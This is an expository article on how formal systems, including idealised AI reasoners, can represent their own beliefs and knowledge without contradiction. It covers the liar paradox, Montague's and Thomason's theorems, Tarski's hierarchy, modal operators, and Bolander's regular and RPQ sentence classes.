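# How an AI system can describe itself without contradicting itself

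## Why a system that can talk about its own sentences can contradict itself

Self-reference is the capacity of a language, theory or program to contain descriptions of itself. Philosophers have studied it since antiquity, mostly through the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true." Historians often credit the paradox to Eubulides the Megarian, who lived in the fourth century BC. In the twentieth century, logicians turned it into theorems about what a formal theory can consistently contain. Artificial intelligence researchers then ran into those theorems because they wanted reasoning programs to represent their own knowledge and beliefs, and the most direct way of writing these down turned out to be inconsistent.

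The theorems are about systems that derive their conclusions from axioms. Language models learn to describe themselves from data, and whether the theorems also apply to them is a separate question. The source of the contradiction is easiest to see in an idealised system that reasons from axioms.

### What self-description requires

Take a software assistant that stores its beliefs as sentences of a formal language and adds to them by logical inference. Two things it might usefully output are "some of my beliefs are false" and "everything I output, I believe". The first is ordinary modesty and the second is a guarantee of sincerity. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, used the first as an example of what an intelligent reasoner should be able to represent to itself, and wrote it like this:

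∃x (Bel(x) ∧ ¬True(x))

In words, there is some x that the assistant believes and that is not true. Bolander (2003), in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, discussed a close relative of the second, a user's belief that a system utters only what it believes. Put in the assistant's own mouth it becomes

∀x (Output(x) → Bel(x))

or, for every x, if the assistant outputs x then it believes x. "Bel", "True" and "Output" are here self-predicates, meaning predicates that a system applies to its own sentences, beliefs, outputs or abilities.

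Both formulas need the variable x. The assistant cannot replace the first with a concrete example, because an assistant that could identify the false belief would delete it. It cannot replace the second with particular cases, because "If I output that the door is open, I believe that the door is open" covers only one output, and a language has infinitely many sentences. So x has to range over sentences, which requires a language that can refer to sentences as well as to doors and users. The formulas are also sentences of that language, so x ranges over them too. When the assistant outputs "everything I output, I believe", that output is one of the things it describes. This self-reference results from letting x range over all sentences, even if nobody planned it.

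A quotation name is a term that names a sentence of the same language, written "A" for the sentence A. The sentence *the door is open* is about a door, while its name, "the door is open", refers to a string of words. We can use the name to say that the string has four words or that the assistant output it yesterday. Theories of arithmetic can refer only to numbers, so logicians give each sentence a code number, called its Gödel number, and use the numeral for that number as the sentence's name. Because a machine can compute the coding, arithmetic can then prove facts about sentences, such as how long one is or what results from replacing one of its terms with another.

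Bel, as used so far, is a predicate. It applies to a name, as "tall" applies to "Anna", and in Bel("the door is open") the name is the quoted sentence. Logicians more often write belief and knowledge with a modal operator, a symbol such as "it is believed that". Like "not", it attaches directly to a sentence to form a longer one. The two notations look interchangeable in simple cases, but they differ once a variable appears. An operator needs a sentence after it, and a variable standing for an object is not a sentence, so "it is believed that x" is as ungrammatical as "not x" would be if x stood for Anna. As Bolander points out, "agent 1 believes that everything agent 2 knows, agent 1 knows too" therefore cannot be written in the classical operator notation. The assistant's two sentences cannot be written in it for the same reason.

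Predicates have a second advantage over operators, which the logician Richard Montague argued for before he found the difficulty now named after him. Suppose Bill and Kathy share a telephone number, and John knows the number only as Bill's. Ordinary logic lets us replace a term with another term for the same thing. If belief is an operator, this rule applies to the words "Bill's number" within its scope, so from John's belief about Bill's number we can derive a belief about Kathy's that John may not have. Perlis, who gives this example, notes that quotation removes the problem, because the name of a sentence is a single term with no parts that the rule could replace.

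### From harmless self-reference to the liar

A sentence can refer to itself without causing a contradiction. "This sentence contains five words" is true, and "This sentence contains four words", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), is merely false. Even "This sentence is true" produces no contradiction, whether we suppose it true or false.

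Formal languages usually lack a phrase like "this sentence", and one might hope that they therefore escape the liar. The diagonal lemma removes the hope. It states that for any predicate F of sentences, a theory containing elementary arithmetic has a sentence S for which it can prove

S ↔ F("S")

For a property F that arithmetic can express, we can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to the statement that S has F. If a formula has one gap, marked x, its self-application is the sentence we get by filling the gap with the formula's own quotation name. Arithmetic can compute self-applications because doing so only requires replacing symbols. Let B(x) be the formula "the self-application of x has the property F", and let S be the self-application of B(x). By the meaning of B, S is equivalent to the statement that the self-application of B(x) has the property F. That self-application is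 S, so S ↔ F("S").

If F is "is more than ten symbols long", the lemma yields a sentence equivalent to a claim about its own length, and the theory can prove or refute that claim by counting symbols. The sentence contains a description that happens to pick it out rather than a direct reference to itself, but in proofs it behaves as if it had one.

A designer could try to withhold the tools for this construction. Perlis argued that this would sacrifice too much, because everyday talk about language uses the same tools. When people say "if you had said 'John is here' instead of 'Mr. Smith is here', I would have understood", they name a sentence, alter it, and discuss the result. A program that could not follow this remark would be poor at conversation. Yet a language that can name its own expressions, and can describe in general terms the result of substituting one for another, has what the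 lemma requires.

The contradiction enters with the rules for a particular predicate. For truth the natural rule is the truth schema:

True("A") ↔ A, for every sentence A

"The door is open" is true if and only if the door is open. Rules like this make a truth predicate useful. Someone who accepts that everything in a manual is true, and reads "the valve turns left" in it, needs such a rule to conclude from the sentence's truth that the valve turns left.

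The logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent theory extending arithmetic can contain the whole schema. Gödel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to have proved the result before him. The proof feeds the predicate "is not true" into the diagonal lemma, which returns a liar sentence, that is, a sentence L equivalent to the statement that L is not true:

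1. L ↔ ¬True("L"), by the diagonal lemma.
2. True("L") ↔ L, by the truth schema applied to L.
3. True("L") ↔ ¬True("L"), from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 implies that L is untrue if it is true, and true if it is untrue. In classical logic there is no third case, so this is a contradiction, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. An assistant reasoning by these rules could therefore derive both that the door is open and that it is closed, from premises unrelated to doors.

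Banning sentences that refer to themselves does not remove the cause of these contradictions. It still allows the postcard paradox, in which the front of a card reads "the sentence on the back is true" and the back reads "the sentence on the front is false". In 1985 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described an infinite row of sentences, each equivalent to the claim that all the later ones are untrue. The row leads to a contradiction even though no sentence in it refers to itself or to anything that leads back to it. Philosophers still argue over whether the row as a whole is self-referential.

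Banning "not" does not help either, because of Curry's paradox. Let P be any sentence, and let C be a sentence, again supplied by the diagonal lemma, with C ↔ (True("C") → P). Suppose that C is true. Then C holds by the truth schema, so if C is true, P follows. Since we supposed that C is true, we get P. This proves "if C is true, then P" without assuming that C is true. But that conditional is equivalent to C, so C holds, so C is true, and therefore P. The argument proves any P, and constructing C requires no negation.

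### What a system cannot know about itself

The truth schema holds in both directions, but a designer might hope that a weaker schema would be enough. Knowledge seems like a good candidate because its schema holds in only one direction. Everything the assistant knows is true, but it doesn't know everything that is true.

The paradox of the knower derives a contradiction from the sentence "No one knows this sentence". If the sentence were false, someone would know it, and since people can only know what is true, it would also be true. So it must be true. But anyone who follows this proof comes to know the sentence, which makes it false.

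David Kaplan and Montague discussed the paradox in 1960, and in 1963 Montague turned it into a theorem. Write K("A") for "the system knows A". The theorem concerns four principles, each meant to hold for all sentences A and B:

- Factivity: K("A") → A. What the system knows is true.
- Known factivity: K("K("A") → A"). The system knows that its knowledge is true.
- Arithmetic: K("A") whenever A is a theorem of arithmetic.
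- Closure: K("A → B") → (K("A") → K("B")). The system knows what follows from what it knows.

By Montague's theorem, any theory that extends arithmetic and contains all four is inconsistent. The proof below condenses a sixteen-line version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Bolander. It begins by applying the diagonal lemma to the predicate "the system does not know", which gives a sentence N.

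1. N ↔ ¬K("N"), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K("N") → N, by factivity.
3. ¬K("N"). Suppose the system knew N. Then N would hold by line 2, and by line 1 the system would not know N. The supposition refutes itself.
4. N, from lines 1 and 3.
5. K("N ↔ ¬K("N")"). Line 1 needed only arithmetic, so the arithmetic principle applies to it.
6. K("K("N") → N"), by known factivity.
7. K("¬K("N")"). Line 3 followed from lines 1 and 2 by elementary logic. The system knows those two lines (lines 5 and 6) and it knows elementary logic, so by closure it knows line 3.
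8. K("N"), by closure again, from lines 5 and 7.
9. Lines 3 and 8 contradict each other.

In the first four lines, a reasoner works out that N holds. Lines 5 to 8 repeat this reasoning inside the system's knowledge. The system needs known factivity (line 6) to begin, because without it the system would have no reason to think that knowing N implies N.

Montague's theorem includes Tarski's as a special case, because any predicate that satisfies the truth schema also satisfies all four of Montague's principles. Factivity is one half of the schema, and the other three follow from applying the schema to sentences that the theory already proves. Montague therefore derived a contradiction from much weaker assumptions than Tarski's, which troubled people who had thought that the liar paradox was peculiar to truth.

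The principle most open to dispute is closure, because no actual program draws every consequence of what it knows. One answer is to read K as "knowable" instead of "known", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, so that it does not matter which conclusions a system has reached by a given moment. Perlis gives a stronger answer, a short proof that does not use closure. It assumes factivity and one rule: whenever the theory proves A, it also proves K("A"). Lines 1 to 4 prove N. The rule then gives K("N"), which contradicts line 3. (Montague had a theorem with the same two assumptions; Perlis replaced its arithmetic with an explicit substitution function.) The objection from limited reasoning is therefore weak. An assistant is already inconsistent if its language contains N, it adds "I know A" to its theorems each time it proves A, and it treats "I know A" as implying A.

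Many readers took Montague's theorem as a reason to replace predicates for knowledge with modal operators, since the corresponding operator theories are consistent. But the comparison is uneven. Perlis observed that the language with quotation names has sentences, including N, that the usual operator language cannot form. An axiom stated "for all sentences" therefore asserts more in the language with quotation names, and the extra instances produce the contradiction. *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic*, a later defence of the predicate approach, likewise holds that the theorem counts against predicates only if one adds a further assumption that is far from trivial. These critics are right on the narrow point that the proof shows the four principles and a rich language are jointly inconsistent, but not which of them is at fault.

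### Why belief is no safer

Line 2 of the proof used factivity, the principle that whatever is known is true. Belief isn't factive, since an assistant can believe that the door is open when someone has closed it. One might therefore expect a theory of belief to avoid the contradiction.

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that it is not. With B("A") for "the system believes A", his principles, as Bolander lists them, keep three of Montague's four with belief in place of knowledge. The system believes of each of its beliefs that, if it holds that belief, the belief is true; it believes the theorems of arithmetic; and it believes what follows from its beliefs. Factivity itself goes, and two conditions on belief take its place:

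- Introspection: B("A") → B("B("A")"). If the system believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- Consistency: ¬B("A ∧ ¬A"). The system believes no contradiction.

Arithmetic together with these five principles is inconsistent. Lines 5 to 8 above give most of the proof, because they use the system's confidence in factivity but not factivity itself. Take N with N ↔ ¬B("N") and repeat those lines for belief. Line 7 becomes "the system believes that it does not believe N", and line 8 becomes "the system believes N". By introspection, the system also believes that it believes N. It therefore believes a statement and its negation, so by closure it believes their conjunction, which the consistency condition forbids.

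Perlis states the result without the consistency condition and reaches a different conclusion. The theory about the system then stays consistent, but it describes a system that believes every sentence. For anyone who has to rely on the assistant, this is about as bad as a contradiction in the theory, because the assistant would agree to anything.

The principle that causes the trouble is the system's trust in its own beliefs, B("B("A") → A"), which says that the system believes that if it believes A, then A is true. This seems harmless, since believing something means taking it to be true, and a system that didn't make this connection would seem confused about what believing is. (Löb's theorem sets a related limit on what a theory can prove about its own proofs.) The assistant's remark that some of its beliefs are false is in tension with this trust, but the two do not formally conflict,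 because the trust applies to each belief individually and the remark applies to the whole collection.

Perlis traced both theorems to the absence of time. Montague's and Thomason's systems each hold a general belief about all their own beliefs, including that one. A real reasoner looks back over the beliefs it had a moment ago, and forming a view of them adds a new belief. Perlis gives the example of an agent with exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe that it has exactly two, it then has three, and the new belief is false. If it instead came to believe "I have at least two beliefs", that belief would be true. The diagnosis is plausible, and it suggests that some general beliefs about oneself are safe to hold and others are not. It does not weaken the theorems, which are about theories that leave out time.

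### Where the proofs can be stopped

Tarski's, Montague's and Thomason's proofs lean on a common stock of assumptions, and giving up one is enough to halt them.

They require the language to contain a sentence such as L or N. A designer can keep such sentences out by sorting sentences into levels or by returning to operators, but either method may also exclude the assistant's two opening remarks, which rely on the same names and variables.

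The proofs also depend on applying their rules to L or N, and they apply them only to those sentences and to sentences built from them. Nobody has found anything wrong with the truth schema or factivity for "the door is open". A theory might therefore restrict the rules to a well-behaved part of the language, but it is hard to mark off that part without losing too much.

One can also keep every sentence and change what "true" means. The proofs use "true" in its classical sense, on which L is either true or not true and cannot be both. If L has no truth value, the reasoning about line 3 of Tarski's proof fails. If L can be both true and untrue, as the philosopher Graham Priest holds, the reasoning works and the contradiction it reaches is acceptable, provided the logic no longer lets every sentence follow from a contradiction.

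The last assumption in all three proofs is that the predicate either applies to a sentence or does not, with no degrees in between. In Montague's and Thomason's proofs, this means that a system knows or believes a sentence outright or not at all, and that it reasons about its own knowledge or beliefs in the same exact terms. A system that gave N some intermediate probability, and knew its own probabilities only to within a margin, would not satisfy this assumption. Proposals for avoiding the contradiction differ mainly in which of the proofs' assumptions they drop, and none has won general agreement.

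## Ruling out the dangerous sentences with levels or modal operators

If a language cannot form the liar sentence, little else about it has to change. Its logic can stay classical, "true" can keep its ordinary meaning, and the truth schema can hold for every sentence that the truth predicate applies to. A designer can also tell from a sentence's syntax whether the language permits it, without working out whether it leads to a contradiction.

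Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, argued for this solution. He called a language "semantically closed" if it has names for its own expressions, contains words such as "true" that apply to its own sentences, and lets its speakers assert every instance of the truth schema. Such a language is inconsistent if it also obeys ordinary logic. Tarski gave up closed languages rather than change elementary logic, a change whose consequences he thought too obvious to need discussion. In his view, science loses nothing essential. A theory of rocks needs no word for truth, and scientists who want to discuss whether the theory's sentences are true can do so in a second language. He granted that anyone who believes in a single "genuine" language would find the restriction unacceptable.

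### Tarski's levels

The lowest language, L₀, describes doors and valves and has no truth predicate. L₁ contains all of L₀ and a predicate True₁ that applies to the sentences of L₀. L₂ adds True₂, which applies to the sentences of L₁, and so on upwards. Logicians call the language under discussion the object language and the language in which they discuss it the metalanguage, so L₁ is the metalanguage of L₀ and an object language for L₂. Each step has its own truth schema:

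Trueₙ("A") ↔ A, for every sentence A of Lₙ₋₁

A liar sentence would be a sentence S equivalent to ¬Trueₙ("S") for some n. Because S contains Trueₙ, it belongs to Lₙ and to no lower language. But Trueₙ applies only to sentences of Lₙ₋₁, so "¬Trueₙ("S")" is ungrammatical. A larger n does not help, because S would then contain the higher-level predicate and so belong to a higher-level language too.

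Theories of arithmetic need a slightly different version. They name sentences by numerals, and the grammar cannot easily prevent Trueₙ from being applied to the wrong numeral, so the diagonal lemma still supplies an S with S ↔ ¬Trueₙ("S"). The usual remedy is to make Trueₙ false of everything outside Lₙ₋₁. S is outside Lₙ₋₁, so ¬Trueₙ("S") holds, and therefore S holds. This does not lead to a contradiction because the schema for Trueₙ does not cover S. The schema for Trueₙ₊₁ does cover S, so Trueₙ₊₁("S") holds.

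Levels also stop the postcard paradox, since each side of the card would have to be at a higher level than the other. To stop Yablo's infinite row of sentences, the hierarchy must have a lowest level, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Each sentence in the row describes only later ones, so the row would fit into a hierarchy whose levels descend forever.

### What speakers lose with levels

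Artificial intelligence researchers had a use for sentences that Tarski's scientists could do without. Perlis, in *Languages with Self-Reference I* (1985), gave the example "John has a false belief". With levels it becomes

∃xᵢ (Belᵢ₊₁(John, xᵢ) ∧ Falseᵢ₊₁(xᵢ))

and the speaker must put a number in place of i. But someone who suspects that John is wrong about something may have no idea whether the mistake concerns the world or one of John's other beliefs, and so cannot choose the number. The obvious repair is to begin the sentence with "there is a level i such that". That makes i a variable, which needs a level of its own, and it can then no longer range over all levels. The assistant's remark that some of its beliefs are false has the same problem.

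Perlis's other example is "A has no religious beliefs", where A is some agent. One could write a separate sentence for each level, and Perlis mentions a system by the AI researcher Kurt Konolige that allows this. But the result is an infinite set of sentences, not a single statement that a program can reason with. Perlis objected that asking the program whether they all hold would take forever. Denying that they all hold would require an infinitely long "or". One also cannot state the main principle of the theory of levels in general form within the theory, because "whatever is true at any level is so" is not a sentence of any level.

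Saul Kripke gave an example in which no choice of levels works. Suppose Nixon says "All of Jones' utterances about Watergate are true", and Jones says "Most of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false". Each sentence would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet the pair is usually harmless. It becomes paradoxical only if everything else Jones said about Watergate is true and exactly half of Nixon's other remarks about it are false. A grammar that forbids both sentences in advance does so to prevent a paradox that would rarely occur.

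Even if everyday speech has levels that its grammar does not show, as a defender could argue, speakers would have to get those levels right, and Nixon may not know what Jones has said. The defense is stronger for a program with a known limit on levels. If an assistant never forms beliefs more than three levels deep, a designer can write out "John has a false belief" as a disjunction of three sentences, one for each level. Perlis's objection applies where nobody can set the limit beforehand. It also applies, whatever the limit, to statements meant to cover themselves, such as "everything I output, I believe".

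A system also needs more levels as it gets more predicates for describing itself. Rosenblatt (2014), in *The Knowability Argument and the Syntactic Type-Theoretic Approach*, examined attempts to use levels to block paradoxes about knowledge and necessity. A new paradox appears when both notions are predicates, and he found that giving levels to both is a messy way to avoid it.

### Belief as an operator

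Modal logic provides levels without numbering them. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, illustrates this with a robot that knows the positions of a black, a dotted and a white block. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, and for that it has to represent its own ignorance. Bolander's example concerns knowledge, but it works equally well with B for "the robot believes that":

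B¬B On(striped, white)

The innermost part, On(striped, white), is about blocks. B On(striped, white) means that the robot believes the striped block is on the white one, and the negation means that the robot does not believe this. With the outer B added, the formula means that the robot believes it lacks that belief. The number of nested operators corresponds to Tarski's level. Every operator makes a formula longer, so no formula can occur inside itself.

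In the standard possible-worlds interpretation, the robot believes A if A holds in every world compatible with its beliefs. Suppose two worlds are compatible with its beliefs, whichever of the two it is in. The striped block is on the white block in one and on the floor in the other. Then B On(striped, white) is false in both worlds, because the block is on the floor in one of them. So ¬B On(striped, white) is true in both, and the whole formula is true.

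In modal logic, with K for "it is known that", we can still write p ↔ ¬Kp, which resembles the first line of Montague's proof. But there is no diagonal lemma to make this a theorem for some p, so nobody has to accept it. It is easy to check that S5, the best-known system, is consistent. S5 contains factivity, closure, the principle that an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't (¬KA → K¬KA), and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. If we erase every K, factivity becomes A → A, the principle about ignorance becomes ¬A → ¬A, closure becomes a tautology, and the rule becomes "from A, infer A". A proof of a contradiction in S5 would therefore turn into a proof of a contradiction in ordinary logic, which is consistent.

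Bolander considers the danger of inconsistency the most important argument against predicates, and gives computation as another. A program can decide whether any formula of propositional modal logic, which has no quantifiers, is a theorem. In first-order predicate logic, it can find a proof if there is one, but may search forever if there is none. Modal logic loses this advantage when it gets quantifiers over blocks and people, because it then contains first-order logic. Even so, in *Modal Predicates* (2020), Halbach, who argues for predicates, describes operators as the dominant approach in philosophical logic.

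It has costs apart from self-reference. If two formulas are logically equivalent, they hold in the same worlds, so on the possible-worlds reading a robot that believes one believes the other, however hard the equivalence is to prove. The lack of variables for sentences is a problem even when agents reason about each other. In Bolander's example, a software agent called Ole sends Bill and Sue to search the internet for information on cool jazz. Ole learns that Bill has visited every site that Sue visited, and should conclude that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows. He then needs to question only Bill. With predicates the conclusion is

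∀x (About(x, cool jazz) ∧ K_Sue(x) → K_Bill(x))

The designer of a modal language can add an operator for "knows at least as much as", but has to foresee the need for it and supply its axioms. In a predicate language, the designer can define the notion in terms of knowledge.

### Perlis's theorem on substitution

Perlis suspected that operators looked safer only because modal languages could express less. In 1988 he tested this by extending a modal system with a way to describe a substitution into one of its own formulas and to assert the result.

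Perlis's symbol Sub takes three arguments: the formula to be changed, the new expression and the expression it replaces. The proof needs only the case in which a formula's own quotation name fills its gap, so Sub(x) can be short for "the self-application of x is true". Unrestricted axioms for Sub would produce the liar paradox even without assumptions about knowledge. Perlis therefore used a weaker truth predicate that is consistent by itself and departs from the truth schema only where "not" stands directly before "true". He then added factivity, closure and the rule that the agent knows every theorem.

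Let R(x) be the formula ¬K Sub(x). This is grammatical even though K is an operator, because K attaches to the formula Sub(x) and only Sub takes the variable x as its argument. Let M be the self-application of R(x), which is the sentence ¬K Sub("R(x)").

1. Sub("R(x)") ↔ M, by the axioms for substitution and truth.
2. K(Sub("R(x)") ↔ M), because line 1 is a theorem.
3. K Sub("R(x)") ↔ KM, by closure.
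4. M ↔ ¬KM, from line 3, since M is the negation of its left side.
5. ¬KM. By factivity KM implies M, and by line 4 M implies ¬KM.
6. M, from lines 4 and 5.
7. KM, because line 6 is a theorem. This contradicts line 5.

Line 4 is the equivalence that could be stated but not proved in modal logic, and the rest of the argument follows Montague's. An anonymous referee pointed out to Perlis that the proof does not use the principle about ignorance, so systems weaker than S5 are inconsistent too. Line 3 does use closure. Someone who models agents with limited reasoning could reject that step, but most modal logicians cannot, because the possible-worlds interpretation makes closure valid.

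Under the erasing test, M loses its K and becomes ¬Sub("R(x)"), which is a liar sentence. A restriction that applies only when "not" and "true" are side by side doesn't cover M, because the K separates them. A differently restricted truth predicate might therefore be compatible with the operator. In 2009, Halbach and Philip Welch showed how to reduce a necessity predicate to an operator with the help of truth. But according to *Epistemic Logic, Monotonicity, and the Halbach–Welch Rapprochement Strategy* (2019), a condition in their proof fails for almost all possible-worlds theories of knowledge.

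Perlis has a second theorem, in which Sub is itself an operator and the language needs neither names nor variables. Sub(P, Q, A) is now equivalent to the result of putting Q for every occurrence of A in P except the last. Take any simple sentence P and consider

Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P)

The instruction is to replace the first two Ps in ¬Sub(P, P, P) with ¬Sub(P, P, P). The result is the displayed formula with "not" in front, so the displayed formula is equivalent to its own negation. This theorem is a weaker objection to modal logic than the first, because its Sub depends on how a formula is spelled, whereas the operators of possible-worlds semantics depend only on the worlds in which a formula holds. Sub is also unrestricted, like the original truth schema.

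### Whether modal logic needs substitution

Perlis concluded that modal logic loses its advantage once it can express substitution, so one might as well stay with first-order logic. He also conceded that plain S5 is consistent. A modal logician can accept both theorems and leave out substitution, since the robot with the striped block does not need it.

Perlis insisted on this because people discuss changes of wording all the time. But he divided Sub into two steps, forming the new expression and asserting it, and only their combination does harm. A modal system can contain arithmetic, and with it every fact about what results from replacing "Mr. Smith" with "John". The statements of those facts contain no K, so the erasing test still shows that the system is consistent if arithmetic is. The system lacks only the step from the name of a sentence to the sentence itself, such as the step from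 trusting a manual to concluding something about a valve.

Quantifiers over propositions recover part of the loss. Bolander mentioned higher-order modal logic as a possible way out that he had not investigated. In such a logic the variable p stands where a sentence would stand, so "some of my beliefs are false" becomes

∃p (Bp ∧ ¬p)

If O means "I output that", the guarantee of sincerity becomes ∀p (Op → Bp). The propositional variables alone don't produce a contradiction, because the erasing test works for them as well. Perlis thought in 1985 that modal logic with such variables "appears inconsistent", but his later theorems required a connection to spelling.

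The philosopher Arthur Prior derived a strange consequence of this logic. Suppose an assistant outputs that everything it outputs is false. This output cannot be true, because it would then be false. So it is false, and the logic implies that the assistant must also have output something else that is true. Yet a program could print only those words and stop. Prior accepted the result and held that in such a case the words do not express what they seem to. Whether an output expresses anything then depends on what else the assistant has output, so a designer cannot tell from its wording alone.

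## Keeping the predicate but applying its rules only to safe sentences

Levels and operators prevent the contradiction by restricting what the language can express. A designer can instead leave Montague's sentence N in the language, keep K as a predicate that takes variables, and assert his principles only for sentences that cannot lead to a contradiction. K("N") → N is then no longer an axiom, so his proof stops at its second line.

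The designer needs a class of sentences that a program can recognise by their form, and a proof that the principles for this class never lead to a contradiction. Removing only the sentences that appear in known paradoxes would not be enough, since someone may find another paradox. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque defined such a class in 1988. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus enlarged it in 1998, and Bolander enlarged it again in 2003.

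### Regular sentences

Des Rivières and Levesque called their safe sentences regular. In Bolander's version of the definition, three rules generate the regular formulas:

- A simple formula without K, such as On(striped, white), is regular.
- Putting "not" or "there is an x such that" in front of a regular formula, or "and" between two of them, gives a regular formula.
- If A is regular, so is K("A").

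The other logical words, such as "or", "if" and "every", are abbreviations for combinations of these. The same rules apply to belief and truth, with B or True in place of K. A regular sentence is a regular formula with no free variables.

K enters a formula only through the third rule, so it always stands in front of a quotation name and never in front of a bare variable. The robot's K("¬K("On(striped, white)")") is therefore regular. A variable may still occur inside the quotation marks if the language has names for formulas with gaps. One of Bolander's examples is

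∃x K("telephone(Mike) = x")

which means that there is a number the system knows to be Mike's. Here x stands for a telephone number. In the next example it stands for a sentence:

B_user("∀x (Utter(system, x) → B_system(x))")

The sentence "The user believes that the system utters only what it believes" does not look paradoxical, but it is not regular, because B_system applies directly to x.

N is not regular either, for the same reason. We can write it as ∀x (D(x) → ¬K(x)), where the formula D describes N and nothing else. Without K(x), we could not get from the description to a claim about knowledge.

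Des Rivières and Levesque proved that arithmetic remains consistent when one adds either Montague's four principles or Thomason's principles of belief for all regular sentences. They obtained both results by translating from a modal logic. Bolander concluded that a designer who needs only regular sentences could have used operators from the start, because every regular sentence has a counterpart in modal logic. The reason for preferring predicates was that they allow statements about everything an agent knows or believes, but those statements are not regular.

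### Guarded quantifiers

Morreau and Kraus readmitted some of them. They added a predicate P, which is meant to pick out a class of sentences, and allowed K to apply to a variable x if the quantifier for x carries P as a guard. A guarded quantifier has the form ∀x (P(x) → ...) or ∃x (P(x) ∧ ...). They named the resulting formulas RPQ, for "regular formulas with propositional quantification". With a guard, the user's belief becomes

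B_user("∀x (P(x) → (Utter(system, x) → B_system(x)))")

This sentence is RPQ, but the version without P is not. Morreau and Kraus showed that both consistency results still hold when the principles cover all RPQ sentences.

How much this gains depends on what P is true of. Bolander objected that Morreau and Kraus's axioms allow P to be true of nothing. The guarded sentence would then be trivially true because it would cover no utterances, and the theorem would add almost nothing to the earlier one. He granted that they did not intend this and that P is true of something in the model they constructed. His own proof in the 2003 conference paper uses a model in which P is true of exactly the regular sentences.

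On that reading, the user's belief covers what the system utters about doors, about what it believes about doors, and so on to any depth, but not the utterance "everything I utter, I believe", which is not regular. This in effect brings back two of Tarski's levels, a lower one containing the regular sentences and an upper one containing generalisations about them.

They are much roomier than Tarski's, however. With a guard, "John has a false belief" becomes

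∃x (P(x) ∧ Bel(John, x) ∧ ¬True(x))

and the speaker need not choose a level, because P is true of regular sentences with one layer of quotation and of those with fifty. The speaker only has to assume that John's mistake is not itself a generalisation about beliefs.

Bolander's larger class drops the guard where K(x) does not stand under a negation. He calls a sentence weakly RPQ if every K(x) in it is either guarded or free of "not". "The system knows something about love" is an example:

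∃x (AboutLove(x) ∧ K(x))

It has no guard, so it is not RPQ, but it is weakly RPQ. "There is something about love that the system does not know" has ¬K(x) in place of K(x) and is not even weakly RPQ.

### How a graph shows that a class is safe

Bolander proved these results using logic programming, in which a programmer writes rules of the form "this holds if those hold" and the computer works out what is true.

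He first replaces the principles of knowledge with the truth schema, K("A") ↔ A, for the safe sentences only. If a class of sentences contains the negation of each member, the conjunction of any two members and K("A") for each member A, then the schema restricted to that class implies all the principles for it. In a model of the schema, the system knows every safe truth. No real system does, but the model is needed only to show that the principles can all be true together, and so can't lead to a contradiction. The proof still works if the designer adds ordinary facts about blocks and doors. Claims of ignorance, such as "the striped block is on the white one and the robot does not know it", are false in the model, so a separate argument is needed to show whether they are compatible with the principles.

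Next, Bolander writes a program with one atom for each sentence of the language. An atom is a label without internal structure that can be on (true) or off (false). The rules connect the atoms as follows:

- The atom for "A and B" is on if the atoms for A and B are both on.
- The atom for "not A" is on if the atom for A is off.
- The atom for "there is an x such that A(x)" is on if, for some name t, the atom for A(t) is on.
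- The atom for K("A") is on if the atom for A is on. This rule exists only for safe A.

The facts about blocks and doors determine whether the remaining simple sentences are true. An atom is false unless some rule makes it true. Any assignment of truth values to the atoms that obeys all the rules gives a model, so we now need to show that one exists.

For this Bolander uses a dependency graph. It has an arrow from each sentence to every sentence whose atom appears in its rules, and a label on the arrow if the rule involves "not". For the robot's sentence about its own ignorance, the graph is a single path:

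```
K("¬K("On(striped, white)")")
      |
      v
¬K("On(striped, white)")
      |  not
      v
K("On(striped, white)")
      |
      v
On(striped, white)
```

The path ends at a fact about blocks, so we can set the atoms by working upwards from it. If the striped block is on the floor, the bottom two atoms are off and the top two are on.

For the liar, let L be ∃x (D(x) ∧ ¬True(x)), where D is true of L alone:

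```
L
      |
      v
D("L") ∧ ¬True("L")  ---->  D("L")
      |
      v
¬True("L")
      |  not
      v
True("L")
      |
      v
L  (and round again)
```

L also has arrows to the instances for all other names, but D is false of those, so they make no difference. The path returns to L after passing through "not" once. The atom for L must therefore be on if it is off and off if it is on, so no setting satisfies the rules.

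The paradox requires a path that passes through "not" infinitely often, and a loop alone is not enough. If we remove the "not" from L, we get a version of "This sentence is true". Its path also loops forever, but its atom can be on or off without breaking a rule. Bolander relies on a theorem by Teodor Przymusinski and Taisuke Sato, which guarantees a setting that obeys all the rules if no infinite path passes through "not" infinitely often.

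We still need to show that the safe sentences produce no such path. The arrows for "and", "not" and "there is" all lead to a sentence with fewer logical symbols, so an infinite path must also use the arrow from K("A") to A, and use it infinitely often. That arrow removes a layer of quotation marks. Only replacing the x in K(x) with a quotation name can put a layer back. Regular sentences contain no K(x), so the layers eventually run out and every path ends. In the liar's graph, the first arrow replaces x with the name "L", which restores the layer that the last arrow removes.

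For RPQ sentences, Bolander deletes the arrows to instances in which x names a sentence that is not regular. P is false of such sentences, so these instances cannot affect the result. The remaining arrows lead into regular sentences, where paths end. Weakly RPQ sentences can have infinite paths, but these pass through "not" only finitely many times.

Bolander's theorem about this last class, the weakly RPQ sentences, covers the truth schema but not Montague's or Thomason's principles. The class does not contain the negations of all its members. Negating "the system knows something about love", for example, puts K(x) under "not", which takes the sentence out of the class. Because these negations are missing, the restricted truth schema no longer implies all the principles of knowledge.

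### Harmless sentences outside the boundary

According to Bolander, one of the simplest sentences that are not weakly RPQ has the form ∃x (D(x) ∧ ¬True(x)), which is also the form of L. If we replace D with Bel, the sentence means that some of the assistant's beliefs are false. It is a liar sentence if it is the assistant's only belief, but it is true if the assistant also wrongly believes that the door is open. The wording is the same in both cases, so a test of form has to admit the sentence in both or exclude it in both.

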